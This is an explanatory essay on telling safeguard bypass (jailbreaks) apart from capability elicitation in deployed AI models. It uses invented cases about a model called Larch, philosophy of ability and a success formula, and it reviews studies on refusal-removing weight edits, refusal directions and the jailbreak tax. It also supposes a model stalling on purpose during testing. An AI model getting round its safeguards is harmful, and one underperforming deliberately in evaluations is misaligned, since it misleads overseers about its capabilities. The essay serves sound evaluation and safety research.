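# Safeguard bypass and capability elicitation in deployed AI models

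## What a model can do, what it will do, and what it is allowed to do

Safeguard bypass and capability elicitation are two ways of getting more out of a released AI model than its developer expected. In a bypass, better known as a jailbreak, someone gets the model to give help that the developer tried to block. In elicitation, someone improves the model's performance with clearer prompts, better tools, more computing power or light further training. Both concern general-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which write text and code on request and can now work through long computer tasks largely unattended. The difference matters mainly in hazardous fields such as weapons and computer intrusion, where developers judge before release how much harm a model could enable and choose safeguards to match.

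Two invented reports about one model, Larch, illustrate these differences. A few weeks after a company releases Larch, a user reports that it gave a detailed answer to a question about producing a toxin. Larch had refused the same question many times, and the company runs a filter that should have caught the answer, but the user had found a wording that got past both the refusals and the filter. In the same month, a security consultant, working with permission, reports that Larch carried out a full break-in on a practice copy of an office network. The company's testers had given Larch the same exercise before release. It stalled about a third of the way through, and they wrote that the task was beyond its ability. Larch had not refused any of the consultant's requests. The consultant had connected it to better tools, given it a place to keep notes, and let it run for a weekend.

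A newspaper could run the toxin report and the network report under the same headline. To tell them apart, a reader needs some knowledge of how a model acquires skills and learns to refuse requests, and of the systems a company builds around it.

### Where skill and refusals come from

Most of a model's skill comes from pretraining, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through a neural network. When the network gets something wrong, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then owns the weights of a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled way of responding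 to requests.

Developers then train the base model further. They may fine-tune it on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some of this training adds skill. For example, a model gets better at code and mathematics when it is rewarded for answers that pass a program's checks. Other training shapes the model's behaviour, including refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining hazardous requests until it does so routinely.

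A refusal is weak evidence about skill. A model that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen may or may not be able to explain it competently, and the refusal looks the same either way. A developer who wants the model to lack the knowledge has to act earlier, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a use of data curation.

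Refusal also comes in degrees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the test record published with the models, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The model did better on Anthropic's own website, where the company puts a few paragraphs of standing instructions, including safety instructions, before every conversation. These instructions changed what the model would do without changing its weights.

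### What the company puts around the model

People usually use a model as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers put a good part of their protection in the system around the model, including classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests or answers and flag the hazardous ones. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model in technical fields, a flagged query usually goes to an older Claude model (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology), so the user may still get an answer from a weaker model.

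Access tiers also affect what a model is allowed to do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations with legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards. A vaccine researcher with Mythos access and a student with a Fable subscription can therefore ask the same model the same question and be treated differently. Anthropic monitors both tiers, and by default it keeps data from Fable models for 30 days so that it can look for misuse.

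Developers stack these measures because any one of them can fail. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. The measures also inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than before because the model had become better at cyber tasks, and it acknowledges that the classifiers still block some harmless work as a result.

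### Measuring skill with the refusals out of the way

These protections get in the way when the developer wants to know what the model can do. If a tester gives a model 100 virology questions and it declines 40, it cannot score above 60, even if it could have answered them all correctly. Developers therefore keep a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, and test it on the hazardous questions. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls these "low-refusal models" and justifies their use on the grounds that people with modest resources can reach the masked skills anyway, through jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning.

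Anthropic tested whether its Opus 5 model could run a harmful online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained version refused, which left open whether it had the ability. The helpful-only version tried, but remained well below the skill that an autonomous operation needs. When Anthropic ran its influence test on the later Mythos 5.1, the helpful-only version scored inside the range that the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer separated strong models, and because its targets were simulated people.

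A helpful-only model gives an imperfect measure of capability. The one Anthropic used for its biology tests of Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier point in training than the released model, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

Removing a model's refusals shows what it can do in the set-up the tester chose, and its abilities depend heavily on that set-up. A model on its own can only produce text about train fares. It can compare the fares and fill in the booking form if it has a scaffold, which is surrounding software that provides a browser, a file for notes and a loop in which the model plans, acts and checks the result.

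Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the computing used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system that answered immediately said "sugar cube" and defended the choice line by line. A reasoning system, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose the coffee bean. Test-time compute can also go toward more attempts at the same problem or more copies of the model. Anthropic reports, for example, that Fable 5.2 can coordinate over a thousand subordinate agents.

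The riddle is not a clean comparison, since reasoning systems also get extra training in how to reason. But the same survey finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from computing at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from larger models and more pretraining. Some of a model's performance therefore depends on whoever sets it up and pays for the computing, which in the invented case was the consultant.

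### When a skill counts as dangerous

To estimate how much harm a model's skill could do, testers try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already have. Measuring the skill alone is not enough, even if the measurement is correct. A model that perfectly recites a recipe gives no uplift if anyone can find that recipe with a search engine.

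*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a study in which non-experts tried to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet. If one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, for example, that odds ratio would mean a little over half of the model group did. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that using models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure, so the help with writing a protocol did not clearly carry over to handling materials. Those models are more than a year old, so the trial is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a current one.

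Musheno generalizes from cases like these that a skill is dangerous once it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno calls the danger significant if more people can then cause the harm, or if they can cause it much faster, on a much larger scale, far more reliably or with far less chance of detection. CSIS describes this using ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and its height represents difficulty, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder represents the actor's resources, including money, training, materials and staff, and a model adds rungs to it. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges or uranium, so it may help a state with a civilian nuclear industry climb a little higher but leaves a novice on the ground.

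On this account, neither of the Larch reports is alarming merely because it was unexpected. If Larch's answer about the toxin appears in any university textbook, the safeguard bypass was real but gave the user no new capability. The break-in is more worrying as a capability for an amateur criminal than for an intelligence service, which already has people who can do the same work.

Uplift is also hard to measure because it varies with the person asking. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had outside specialists rate the model's uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Some of that spread may come from the questions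 they asked. A group of Anthropic's science fellows did a similar exercise and found that they had to use their expertise to write queries that produced anything useful.

### The estimate before release

A pre-release hazard estimate combines these pieces into a judgement, made before the public gets the model, of what harm the model could enable. The developer usually does most of the work. Anthropic ran most of its Mythos 5.1 tests in-house and gave outside evaluators a version of the model with safety training, a version without it, or both. Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute designs and runs evaluations of risky capabilities and has carried out several pre-release tests.

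The Frontier Model Forum describes three common methods for assessing models, which differ mainly in the resources they require and how directly they test for harm. The least demanding compares the new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, that experts think attackers need but lack. The most demanding method simulates much of an attack from start to finish, with one group of people using the model and another working without it.

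Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are skill levels they have decided in advance are too risky to release without sufficient safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed CB-1, though it says it is hard to be fully confident, and judges that the model falls short of CB-2. Passing CB-1 triggers safeguards that leave the model's capability unchanged: real-time classifiers, control over who gets exemptions from them, a bug bounty, rapid responses to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the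 weights.

A threshold has sometimes carried a commitment to pause as well as to add safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, committed the company to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on frameworks of this kind.

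The thresholds are not precisely defined. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newest Claude system card, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 stays below the CB-2 threshold but complains that the company has not made clear what score would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work of teams using Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. That is a large increase, and Mowshowitz reasonably objects that nobody outside the company can tell how much larger it would have had to be to cross the threshold.

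An estimate can also go out of date, because prompts and tools improve quickly after a release and a skill out of reach at launch may come within reach months later. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises testers to try as hard as the attackers they have in mind realistically would, and either to leave a margin for better techniques or to treat the result as valid only for a limited time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and what happens in use, mostly referring to models that do better in tests than at real work, whereas Larch's result on the practice network showed a gap in the opposite direction.

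Before release, Larch's testers judged that it could answer the toxin question if nothing stopped it, so the company trained it to refuse and added a filter as a backup. They also judged that Larch could not get through the network. Which of the two reports shows that the testers were wrong about what Larch could do?

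## A definition of each, and a test for telling them apart

The network report shows that Larch's testers misjudged what the model could do, on any ordinary reading of "could". With the toxin, they misjudged only how well its safeguards would hold. A tester might reply that Larch still can't break into anything on its own, and that the consultant's software accounts for the result. Whether that reply works depends on what it means for a model to have a capability.

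### What "can" means for a model

Test performance is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because a model can fail despite having a capability or succeed by chance without it. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that picks every next word at random. On extremely rare occasions it would write a correct proof, but nobody would conclude that it can do mathematics.

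Failing a test can also mislead. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity is expressed on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs, but only because the wording of the question confused her. A base model can fail the same sort of test because it can't answer in the required format, yet still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

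Harding and Sharadin think it would be too permissive to repair the definition by saying that a model can do a task if there is some set-up in which it does the task reliably. They suspect that most people who test models have something like this in mind. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model hasn't added the numbers. The same problem arises more often when a model has memorised the test questions during training.

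They therefore add a condition. In their short version, a model has a capability when it would "reliably succeed" at the task "if it 'tried'". The longer version requires that, under some set of background conditions (a prompt, tools, and settings for how the model picks its words) and across many instances of the task, the output succeeds whenever the best explanation of it is that the model was working on that task and not on something else. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the short version and also concludes that a failed test need not mean the model lacks the skill.

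People try to do things by deciding to, and it's unclear whether language models do the same. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for trying that doesn't require them to. An output counts as an attempt if it changes when the relevant details of the request change, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. A model that is actually adding will change its answer from 57 to 58 when the user replaces 23 with 24, and will still answer 57 when the user writes "the sum of" instead of using a plus sign. The model instructed to output 57 will answer 57 in both cases.

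Refusals also fail this test, so they reveal little about skill. If Larch declines every toxin question in the same two sentences, its output doesn't depend on the chemistry, so it hasn't attempted any of them. Harding and Sharadin would have an evaluator try several set-ups, discard the outputs that aren't attempts, and measure the success rate among the rest in whichever set-up suits the model best. They also caution that the evidence is weak when few attempts remain or when those attempts cover only a narrow range of questions, which is an important limit for heavily safeguarded models.

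The behavioural test has limits, which its proponents admit. Two explanations can fit the same behaviour, and for a very specific task almost any change to the request is relevant. In such cases, they think an evaluator may have to look at what the network computes internally.

### Objections to "would succeed if it tried"

Philosophers have argued over this kind of definition since Hume, and some of the problems they found also apply to models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Keith Lehrer's case of a person with a pathological aversion to red candy. She would take a piece if she chose to, but she can't bring herself to choose, so it seems wrong to say that she is able to take one. Similarly, no prompt could get a model with perfect refusal training to attempt a hazardous task. Harding and Sharadin concede that most people would say such a model had lost the ability, even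 if an attempt would still succeed.

A known amendment to the definition says that someone can do a thing if some action is practically available to them and they would do the thing if they tried that action. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves "practically available" unexplained, and Kearl and Wallace argue that conditional theories in general take for granted the ability to perform basic actions. These objections may well be right about the metaphysics of ability, but they matter little when estimating hazard. A model that never attempts the task never completes it, whether or not its leftover skill counts as an ability, and the developer only has to remember that the skill might come back if somebody retrained the model.

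Luck raises a different problem for the conditional account. A good golfer may try an easy putt and miss, though she can surely make putts like that. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern 2023) describes the opposite case, in which a five-year-old named Susie throws a dart wildly and hits the bullseye. She tried and succeeded, so on the conditional account she was able to hit it. Many philosophers object that ability requires control. Mandelkern disagrees, arguing from the probabilities that people attach to claims about chancy abilities.

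An evaluator can mostly avoid this dispute by reporting a chance of success instead of a yes or no. If the golfer sinks 95% of such putts and Susie hits one bullseye in a hundred, neither the miss nor the hit is puzzling. Likewise, one successful break-in during the consultant's weekend shows that Larch's chance was above zero, but estimating that chance would take repeated runs. Attackers who can easily retry may not care whether the skill was under control.

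Schwarz gives a harder case in *An argument against conditional accounts of ability*. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and a rescuer who doesn't know which can block only one shaft against the rising water. Suppose the miners are in shaft A. A rescuer who would pick A out of a liking for the letter would save them, while Bob, who likes B, would fail. The conditional account implies that the first rescuer can save the miners and Bob can't, although neither knows anything the other doesn't. Similarly, a single test question could make one model seem capable and another not, when both are guessing between two procedures. Schwarz thinks that definitions based on a success rate have the same problem, and they do if the miners are in shaft A every time. But if an evaluator varies the shaft at random over a hundred mines, both rescuers succeed about half the time, which seems the right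 verdict on both. The case therefore supports varied tests more than it counts against the conditional account.

Some researchers doubt that a capability is something inside a model. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) holds that talk of capabilities is justified because it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do, and that one may identify a capability with the corresponding behaviour. The distinction between bypass and elicitation holds on either view, because it concerns how behaviour changes from one set-up to another, which both sides can measure. On either view, a score alone does not establish a capability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only given some theory of what being capable consists in, and show that the performance an evaluator reports can depend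 strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

### The model and the system built on it

The stubborn tester's reply depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and weights, and treat everything else, including the filters and the scaffold, as background conditions. By that definition, the consultant and the testers worked with the same Larch, which had the capability all along. Harding and Sharadin describe this choice as largely a convention, useful because evaluators hold the weights fixed and vary the surroundings. They also allow that a very elaborate scaffold, one that chains many model calls in complicated ways, may be better treated as a new model. So the tester is partly right. Tools and a notes file are ordinary surroundings for a model, but a consultant who had spent a year building a scaffold around Larch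 would deserve a good share of the credit.

The same boundary between model and system applies to filters. If Larch's filter caught every answer about toxins, the model could still produce one, but the system could not deliver it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She still has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve here and now. A filter prevents the use of an ability, as a locked court would, while a scaffold improves performance, as a better racquet would.

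"Some set-up" needs a limit, because otherwise almost any model could count as capable of almost any task. For example, the consultant could have put a finished break-in program among Larch's tools and let Larch start it. The condition about trying rules out part of this, since starting a program is a poor attempt at breaking into a network. The rest of the limit has to come from what people can realistically obtain. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list three sources of capability beyond the model itself: more computing at the time of use, added systems such as scaffolds and tools, and restricted assets such as classified data. Because nobody can test every combination, they suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do.

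That question also helps explain latent capability, which is performance a model can reach in some realistic set-up but did not show in the one testers used. Larch's ability to carry out the break-in was latent for anyone with a professional's tools and the money for a weekend of computing, but effectively absent for a teenager with a chat window.

### Whether help comes, and how good it is

A safeguard bypass changes whether a system gives help that its developer meant to withhold. Elicitation changes how good the help is.

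The phrase "meant to withhold" excludes some cases that look like bypasses. If a nurse asks about dangerous doses of a common painkiller, is mistakenly refused, and gets more help by rewording the question, that isn't a bypass, because the developer never meant to withhold that help from nurses. A laboratory that the developer has vetted and given looser filters isn't bypassing safeguards either.

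Both changes fit into one line of arithmetic:

success = *a* × *c*

Here *a* is the chance that the system makes a real attempt at the task and lets the result through to the user, and *c* is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Refusal training and filters lower *a*, while a better scaffold raises *c*. Prompts can change either one. Harding and Sharadin point out that a few worked examples at the top of a prompt work partly by getting the model to do the intended task rather than another, which raises *a*, whereas asking a model to reason step by step raises *c*, its chance of success once it is trying.

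People who test models often confuse safeguard bypass with capability elicitation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that tests of models' tendencies often fail to separate a tendency from a capability, or from the effect of refusal rules, when the situations vary in difficulty. Yet a model's willingness to do a task can differ sharply from its ability to do it. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) found in *Willing but Unable* that the smallest of three coding models almost never refused to insert a security flaw into safe code, but succeeded less than half the time even with refusals out of the way.

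Suppose Larch makes a real attempt at some hazardous task 10% of the time with its safeguards on, and every time with them off. An attempt succeeds 20% of the time in a basic setup and 55% of the time in a strong one. Multiplying the attempt rate by the success rate gives an overall success rate with safeguards on of 2% in the basic setup and 5.5% in the strong one. With safeguards off, the rates are 20% and 55%.

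| | Basic set-up (*c* = 0.20) | Strong set-up (*c* = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on (*a* = 0.1) | 2% | 5.5% |
| Safeguards off (*a* = 1) | 20% | 55% |

A bypass moves Larch down a column and multiplies its success rate by 10, while elicitation moves it along a row and multiplies the rate by 2.75. Doing both raises the rate from 2% to 55%, a factor of 27.5 (10 × 2.75).

How much of the rise from 2% to 55% is due to the bypass, measured in percentage points, depends on which factor is counted first. If the bypass comes first, it adds 18 points (from 2 to 20) and elicitation adds the other 35. If elicitation comes first, it adds only 3.5 points (from 2 to 5.5) and the bypass adds 49.5. The same bypass accounts for about a third of the rise in the first case and more than nine-tenths in the second, though Larch and the attacker are the same in both.

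The reason is that the two changes amplify each other. Writing *a′* and *c′* for the new values, the total gain is

(*a′* − *a*)*c* + *a*(*c′* − *c*) + (*a′* − *a*)(*c′* − *c*)

which comes to 18 + 3.5 + 31.5 = 53 points. The 31.5 points in the last term appear only when both changes happen, and whichever change comes second collects them. In ratios the difficulty disappears, since the bypass multiplies success by 10 and elicitation multiplies it by 2.75 in either order. An incident report that gives each change as a multiple will therefore agree with another that tells the events the other way round.

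Ratios also have drawbacks. A tenfold rise from 0.02% gives a chance of only one in 500. The multiple for the bypass would be undefined if the safeguards had blocked every attempt, because *a* would be zero. A useful account gives the four cells along with the multiples.

### The test

In a real incident, the investigator isn't given the values of *a* and *c*, but can find out which one an intervention changed by trying it where *a* is already close to 1. If the intervention still improves the results, it is elicitation, because a bypass could hardly raise *a* any further.

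One such place is a helpful-only model, which has no refusals and no filter. The wording that got the toxin answer out of the released Larch should leave the helpful-only version's success rate at 20%, while the consultant's tools should raise it to 55%. The test can also separate the effects of an intervention that both bypasses safeguards and elicits capability. If a package of wording and tools raises the released model's success rate by a factor of 27.5 and the helpful-only model's by 2.75, the bypass accounts for a factor of 10 (27.5 / 2.75).

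Outsiders rarely have a helpful-only model, so they can instead test the technique on a harmless twin, a task that requires the same skills at the same difficulty but that no safeguard would block. For the break-in, the twin might be tracing an obscure fault through an office network of the same size. For the toxin, it might be planning a dye synthesis with as many steps. If the consultant's tools also help Larch find the fault, they are elicitation. If the clever wording doesn't help with the dye synthesis, that suggests a bypass.

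Either kind of improvement is enough to show elicitation, and the two tests won't always give the same result. A reference library on toxins would help the helpful-only model with the toxin question but would be no use for the dye. Providing the library is still elicitation, because it improves the answer and doesn't affect whether Larch gives one.

The harmless twin is the easier test to get wrong. If Larch already manages the twin 98% of the time, even excellent tools can barely raise its score, and the investigator may mistake elicitation for a bypass. The twin must be as difficult as the hazardous task, and surface resemblance is a poor indicator of difficulty. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes an approach from psychological testing that separates the demands of a task from the ability of the system and uses both to predict performance. Rating both tasks this way would at least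 reveal a mismatch. Even with a well-matched twin, the test can show only that the intervention raises that kind of skill, not how skilled the model is at the hazardous task. A developer may have weakened that skill separately by removing dangerous material from the training data.

Refusals cause a smaller error in tests of helpful-only models. Anthropic's helpful-only models still declined a few tasks. If Larch's declined 3% of them, a prompt worded to avoid those refusals could raise its score from 19.4% to 20% without improving the answers it already gave. An investigator should therefore count refusals in the helpful-only runs before drawing conclusions from a small gain.

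### Where the formula breaks down

The equation holds as long as nobody succeeds without an attempt. The table also relies on the assumptions that help is all or nothing, that turning off the safeguards doesn't change *c*, and that better tools don't change *a*.

Partial answers violate the first assumption. Larch might explain the general chemistry but leave out the quantities, or do the early stages of a break-in but decline the last. One can split such a job into steps, each with its own *a* and *c*. If there are five steps, all necessary, and *a* and *c* are both 0.9 at each step, the whole job succeeds about 35% of the time (0.81 to the fifth power, assuming the steps are independent). This method works better for a break-in, where the steps are fairly distinct, than for an essay-length answer that is vague throughout.

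A safeguard can also lower the quality of help without withholding it. Anthropic, for example, sends most flagged queries for Fable 5.2 to an older model. Suppose Larch's developer did the same with the 90% of requests that its safeguards stop, and the older model attempted all of them with a 5% success rate. Users would then succeed 6.5% of the time with safeguards on (2% from Larch and 4.5% from the older model). A bypass that always reached Larch would raise this to 20%, about a threefold increase instead of the tenfold increase without a fallback, and users would notice that an answer they were already getting had improved. The helpful-only test still correctly classifies this as a bypass, since it does nothing for a model that has no fallback.

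Deliberately weak answers are a bigger problem for the formula, because they make *a* look like *c*. If Larch had stalled on purpose in the testers' exercise, the testers would have recorded a low chance of success when in fact it never made a real attempt. The behavioural test for trying is little help here, because a deliberately wrong answer can follow every relevant detail of the question, just as an honest attempt would.

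Finally, a bypass can change *c*, or only appear to. Suppose the filter lets through only the ten mildest questions out of a hundred, and Larch gets six of them right, so its *c* appears to be 0.6. Without the filter, Larch attempts all hundred and gets 20 right. Its *c* appears to have fallen to 0.2, but only because the added questions are harder. Comparing results on the same ten questions before and after the bypass avoids this error.

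Sometimes the fall is real, because the wording that gets past the safeguards also makes the answers worse, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. If a bypass raised *a* from 0.1 to 1 but cut *c* from 0.20 to 0.12, Larch would succeed 12% of the time. That is six times as often as before, whereas it would have been ten times as often if *c* had stayed at 0.20. The same wording would also lower the helpful-only version's score from 20% to 12%, which would make the loss easy to see.

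## Does removing refusals leave skill unchanged?

If a bypass removes only refusals, the model should do a hazardous task exactly as well as if it had never learned to refuse. The most direct check is to remove the refusals from the model itself and see what it can do, as Carleo and colleagues did with their three coding models.

### Willing but unable

Researchers wanted flawed programs for training software that detects security holes, so they took 70 safe Python programs and asked models to rewrite each one with a well-known database flaw. They used three models from Qwen2.5-Coder, a family whose weights anyone can download, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They ran each model on the whole set three times as published, and three more times after an edit to its weights that removed nearly all of its refusals. Three automatic detectors screened the results, and two of the researchers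 read every program that a detector flagged.

| Model size | Programs | Refused before the edit | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Web applications | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion | Short snippets | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7 billion | Web applications | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7 billion | Short snippets | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14 billion | Web applications | 100% | 0% | 88% |
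| 14 billion | Short snippets | 100% | 0% | 97% |

The largest model refused every request before the edit but succeeded about nine times in ten after it. The smallest model had rarely refused, so the edit had little to remove, and its success rate stayed low. When it failed, it often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed code unrelated to the flaw. Since all three models refused almost nothing after the edit, the gap between them in the last column reflects skill. Most of that gap lies between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The largest model beats the middle one only on the short snippets, by about seven points.

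The middle model provides the best evidence on whether the edit changed skill, because it had refused some of the web applications and accepted others. Before the edit, it attempted about 27% of them and succeeded at 81% of those. Afterwards, it attempted all of them and succeeded at 90%. The edit therefore raised the attempt rate, *a*, and left the success rate on attempted tasks, *c*, roughly unchanged. On the short snippets, *c* fell from 99% to 89%, which could be a small real loss, although the rate after the edit varied by about six points from run to run.

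This is a small study of one flaw, in one programming language, with one family of models compressed to run on a laptop. Carleo and colleagues also accepted an edited model only if it still wrote coherent text and code in a separate check, and otherwise adjusted the edit and tried again. Because of this selection, their result shows that someone can remove refusals without visible damage to skill, but not that every attempt avoids such damage.

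A second experiment compared removing refusals with teaching the task. Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, tested three small models on 60 prompts, half of them defensive security tasks such as repairing unsafe code. Removing refusals in the simplest way raised the average security score only from 0.46 to 0.50, while compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47. Light training on similar security tasks raised the score to 0.87 and compliance only to 0.13. Only ten of the prompts were harmful, so the compliance rates are rough, and some of the gain from training may have come from learning what kind of answer scored well. Still, the large gap between 0.50 and 0.87 is hard to explain if refusals were what had held the models back.

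### How cleanly refusals come off

The idea that refusal sits in a small, removable part of a model goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and researchers call a particular pattern across that list a direction. The paper studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Suppressing that direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

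Removing refusals hardly changed the models' general skill. The largest Llama 3 model in the study went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad exam of academic knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school maths. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, where the largest model in each of the five families lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that the test has questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics models refuse. The drop is small, but hazardous skills are also close to those topics, and a general exam would not detect damage to them.

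Later papers complicate the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model it covers has regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, lack of ability and unclear requests. Each kind has its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them produces nearly the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a related finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful when a bypass keeps it from refusing.

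These corrections would matter for skill if refusal were so entangled with everything else that removing it always did damage. The newest measurements suggest that the damage is usually small. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, made 42 edited versions of ten open-weight models, some of them recent, and ran each on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding. The average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. But an adjusted form of one edit, outside those 42, lowered a recent model's scores by 21 points on average and by 53 points on one coding test, so a clumsy removal can still seriously damage a model.

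Young also found that an edited model that no longer refuses doesn't always help. Among the larger models, an automatic judge rated only about 75% of non-refusing answers as harmful. The rest could be vague, evasive or wrong. Some may only have been cut off, since about two-thirds of the edited models' non-refusing answers hit a length limit.

### The price of a disguise

All of these edits require access to the weights. Someone who uses a model over the internet can usually change only the request, and rewording it to avoid a refusal may make the model's answers less accurate, a loss known as the jailbreak tax.

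It is hard to measure whether removing refusals changes a model's skill. Few people can tell a good answer about a weapon from a bad one, and without a version of the model that doesn't refuse, there is no baseline to compare the answer with. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse questions that have known answers.

The researchers chose multiple-choice biology questions and maths problems ranging from primary school to competition level. They gave some models, from the open-weight Llama 3.1 family, a standing instruction to decline one of these subjects, and trained others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, they relied on its existing safety training. They reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drug dealing, and the model refused more than 90% of them. To check that the odd wording didn't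 make the problems harder, they wrote matching problems about unicorns and magic potions and used the score on those as the baseline.

They then tried eight kinds of attack and defined the tax as the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys:

tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy under the attack) / accuracy without refusals

Accuracy under the attack includes only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes. By this measure, Larch's earlier drop from a 20% to a 12% chance of success is a tax of 40%.

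The highest tax across five benchmarks was 92%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally gets 93.9% of the school maths problems right. Under one attack, in which another model rewrote the request, its accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8%. Wrong answers could still look plausible. In one problem, a worker paid in cargo gets several raises, and the model has to compare his earnings with a colleague's. When the cargo was harmless, the model correctly gave a difference of 20 kilograms. When the cargo was drugs, it refused. Under attack, it answered the drug version with a full page of working, but it assigned some of the raises to the wrong shipments and arrived at 7.

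Accuracy stayed nearly intact under other attacks, which retrained the model to answer again or showed it a long series of examples in which an assistant complied. If those attacks can recover the original accuracy, the refusal training can't have destroyed it. Nikolić and colleagues also checked this directly on subjects the models still answered questions about. A small Llama model trained to refuse maths scored 84.6% on questions in the humanities and social sciences, compared with 83.6% before the training.

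An attack's success rate was a poor guide to the quality of the answers it drew. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, and accuracy under attack fell by as much as 26%. A developer who counts only successful bypasses would consider a method that yields nonsense as serious as one that yields the model's best work.

Later work did not support two further results from this study. The study found that the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, lost about as much accuracy under attack as the smaller ones. It also found that the loss was no greater on harder problems. The most damaging attack removed more than 80% of the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest competition maths, but even more on school maths.

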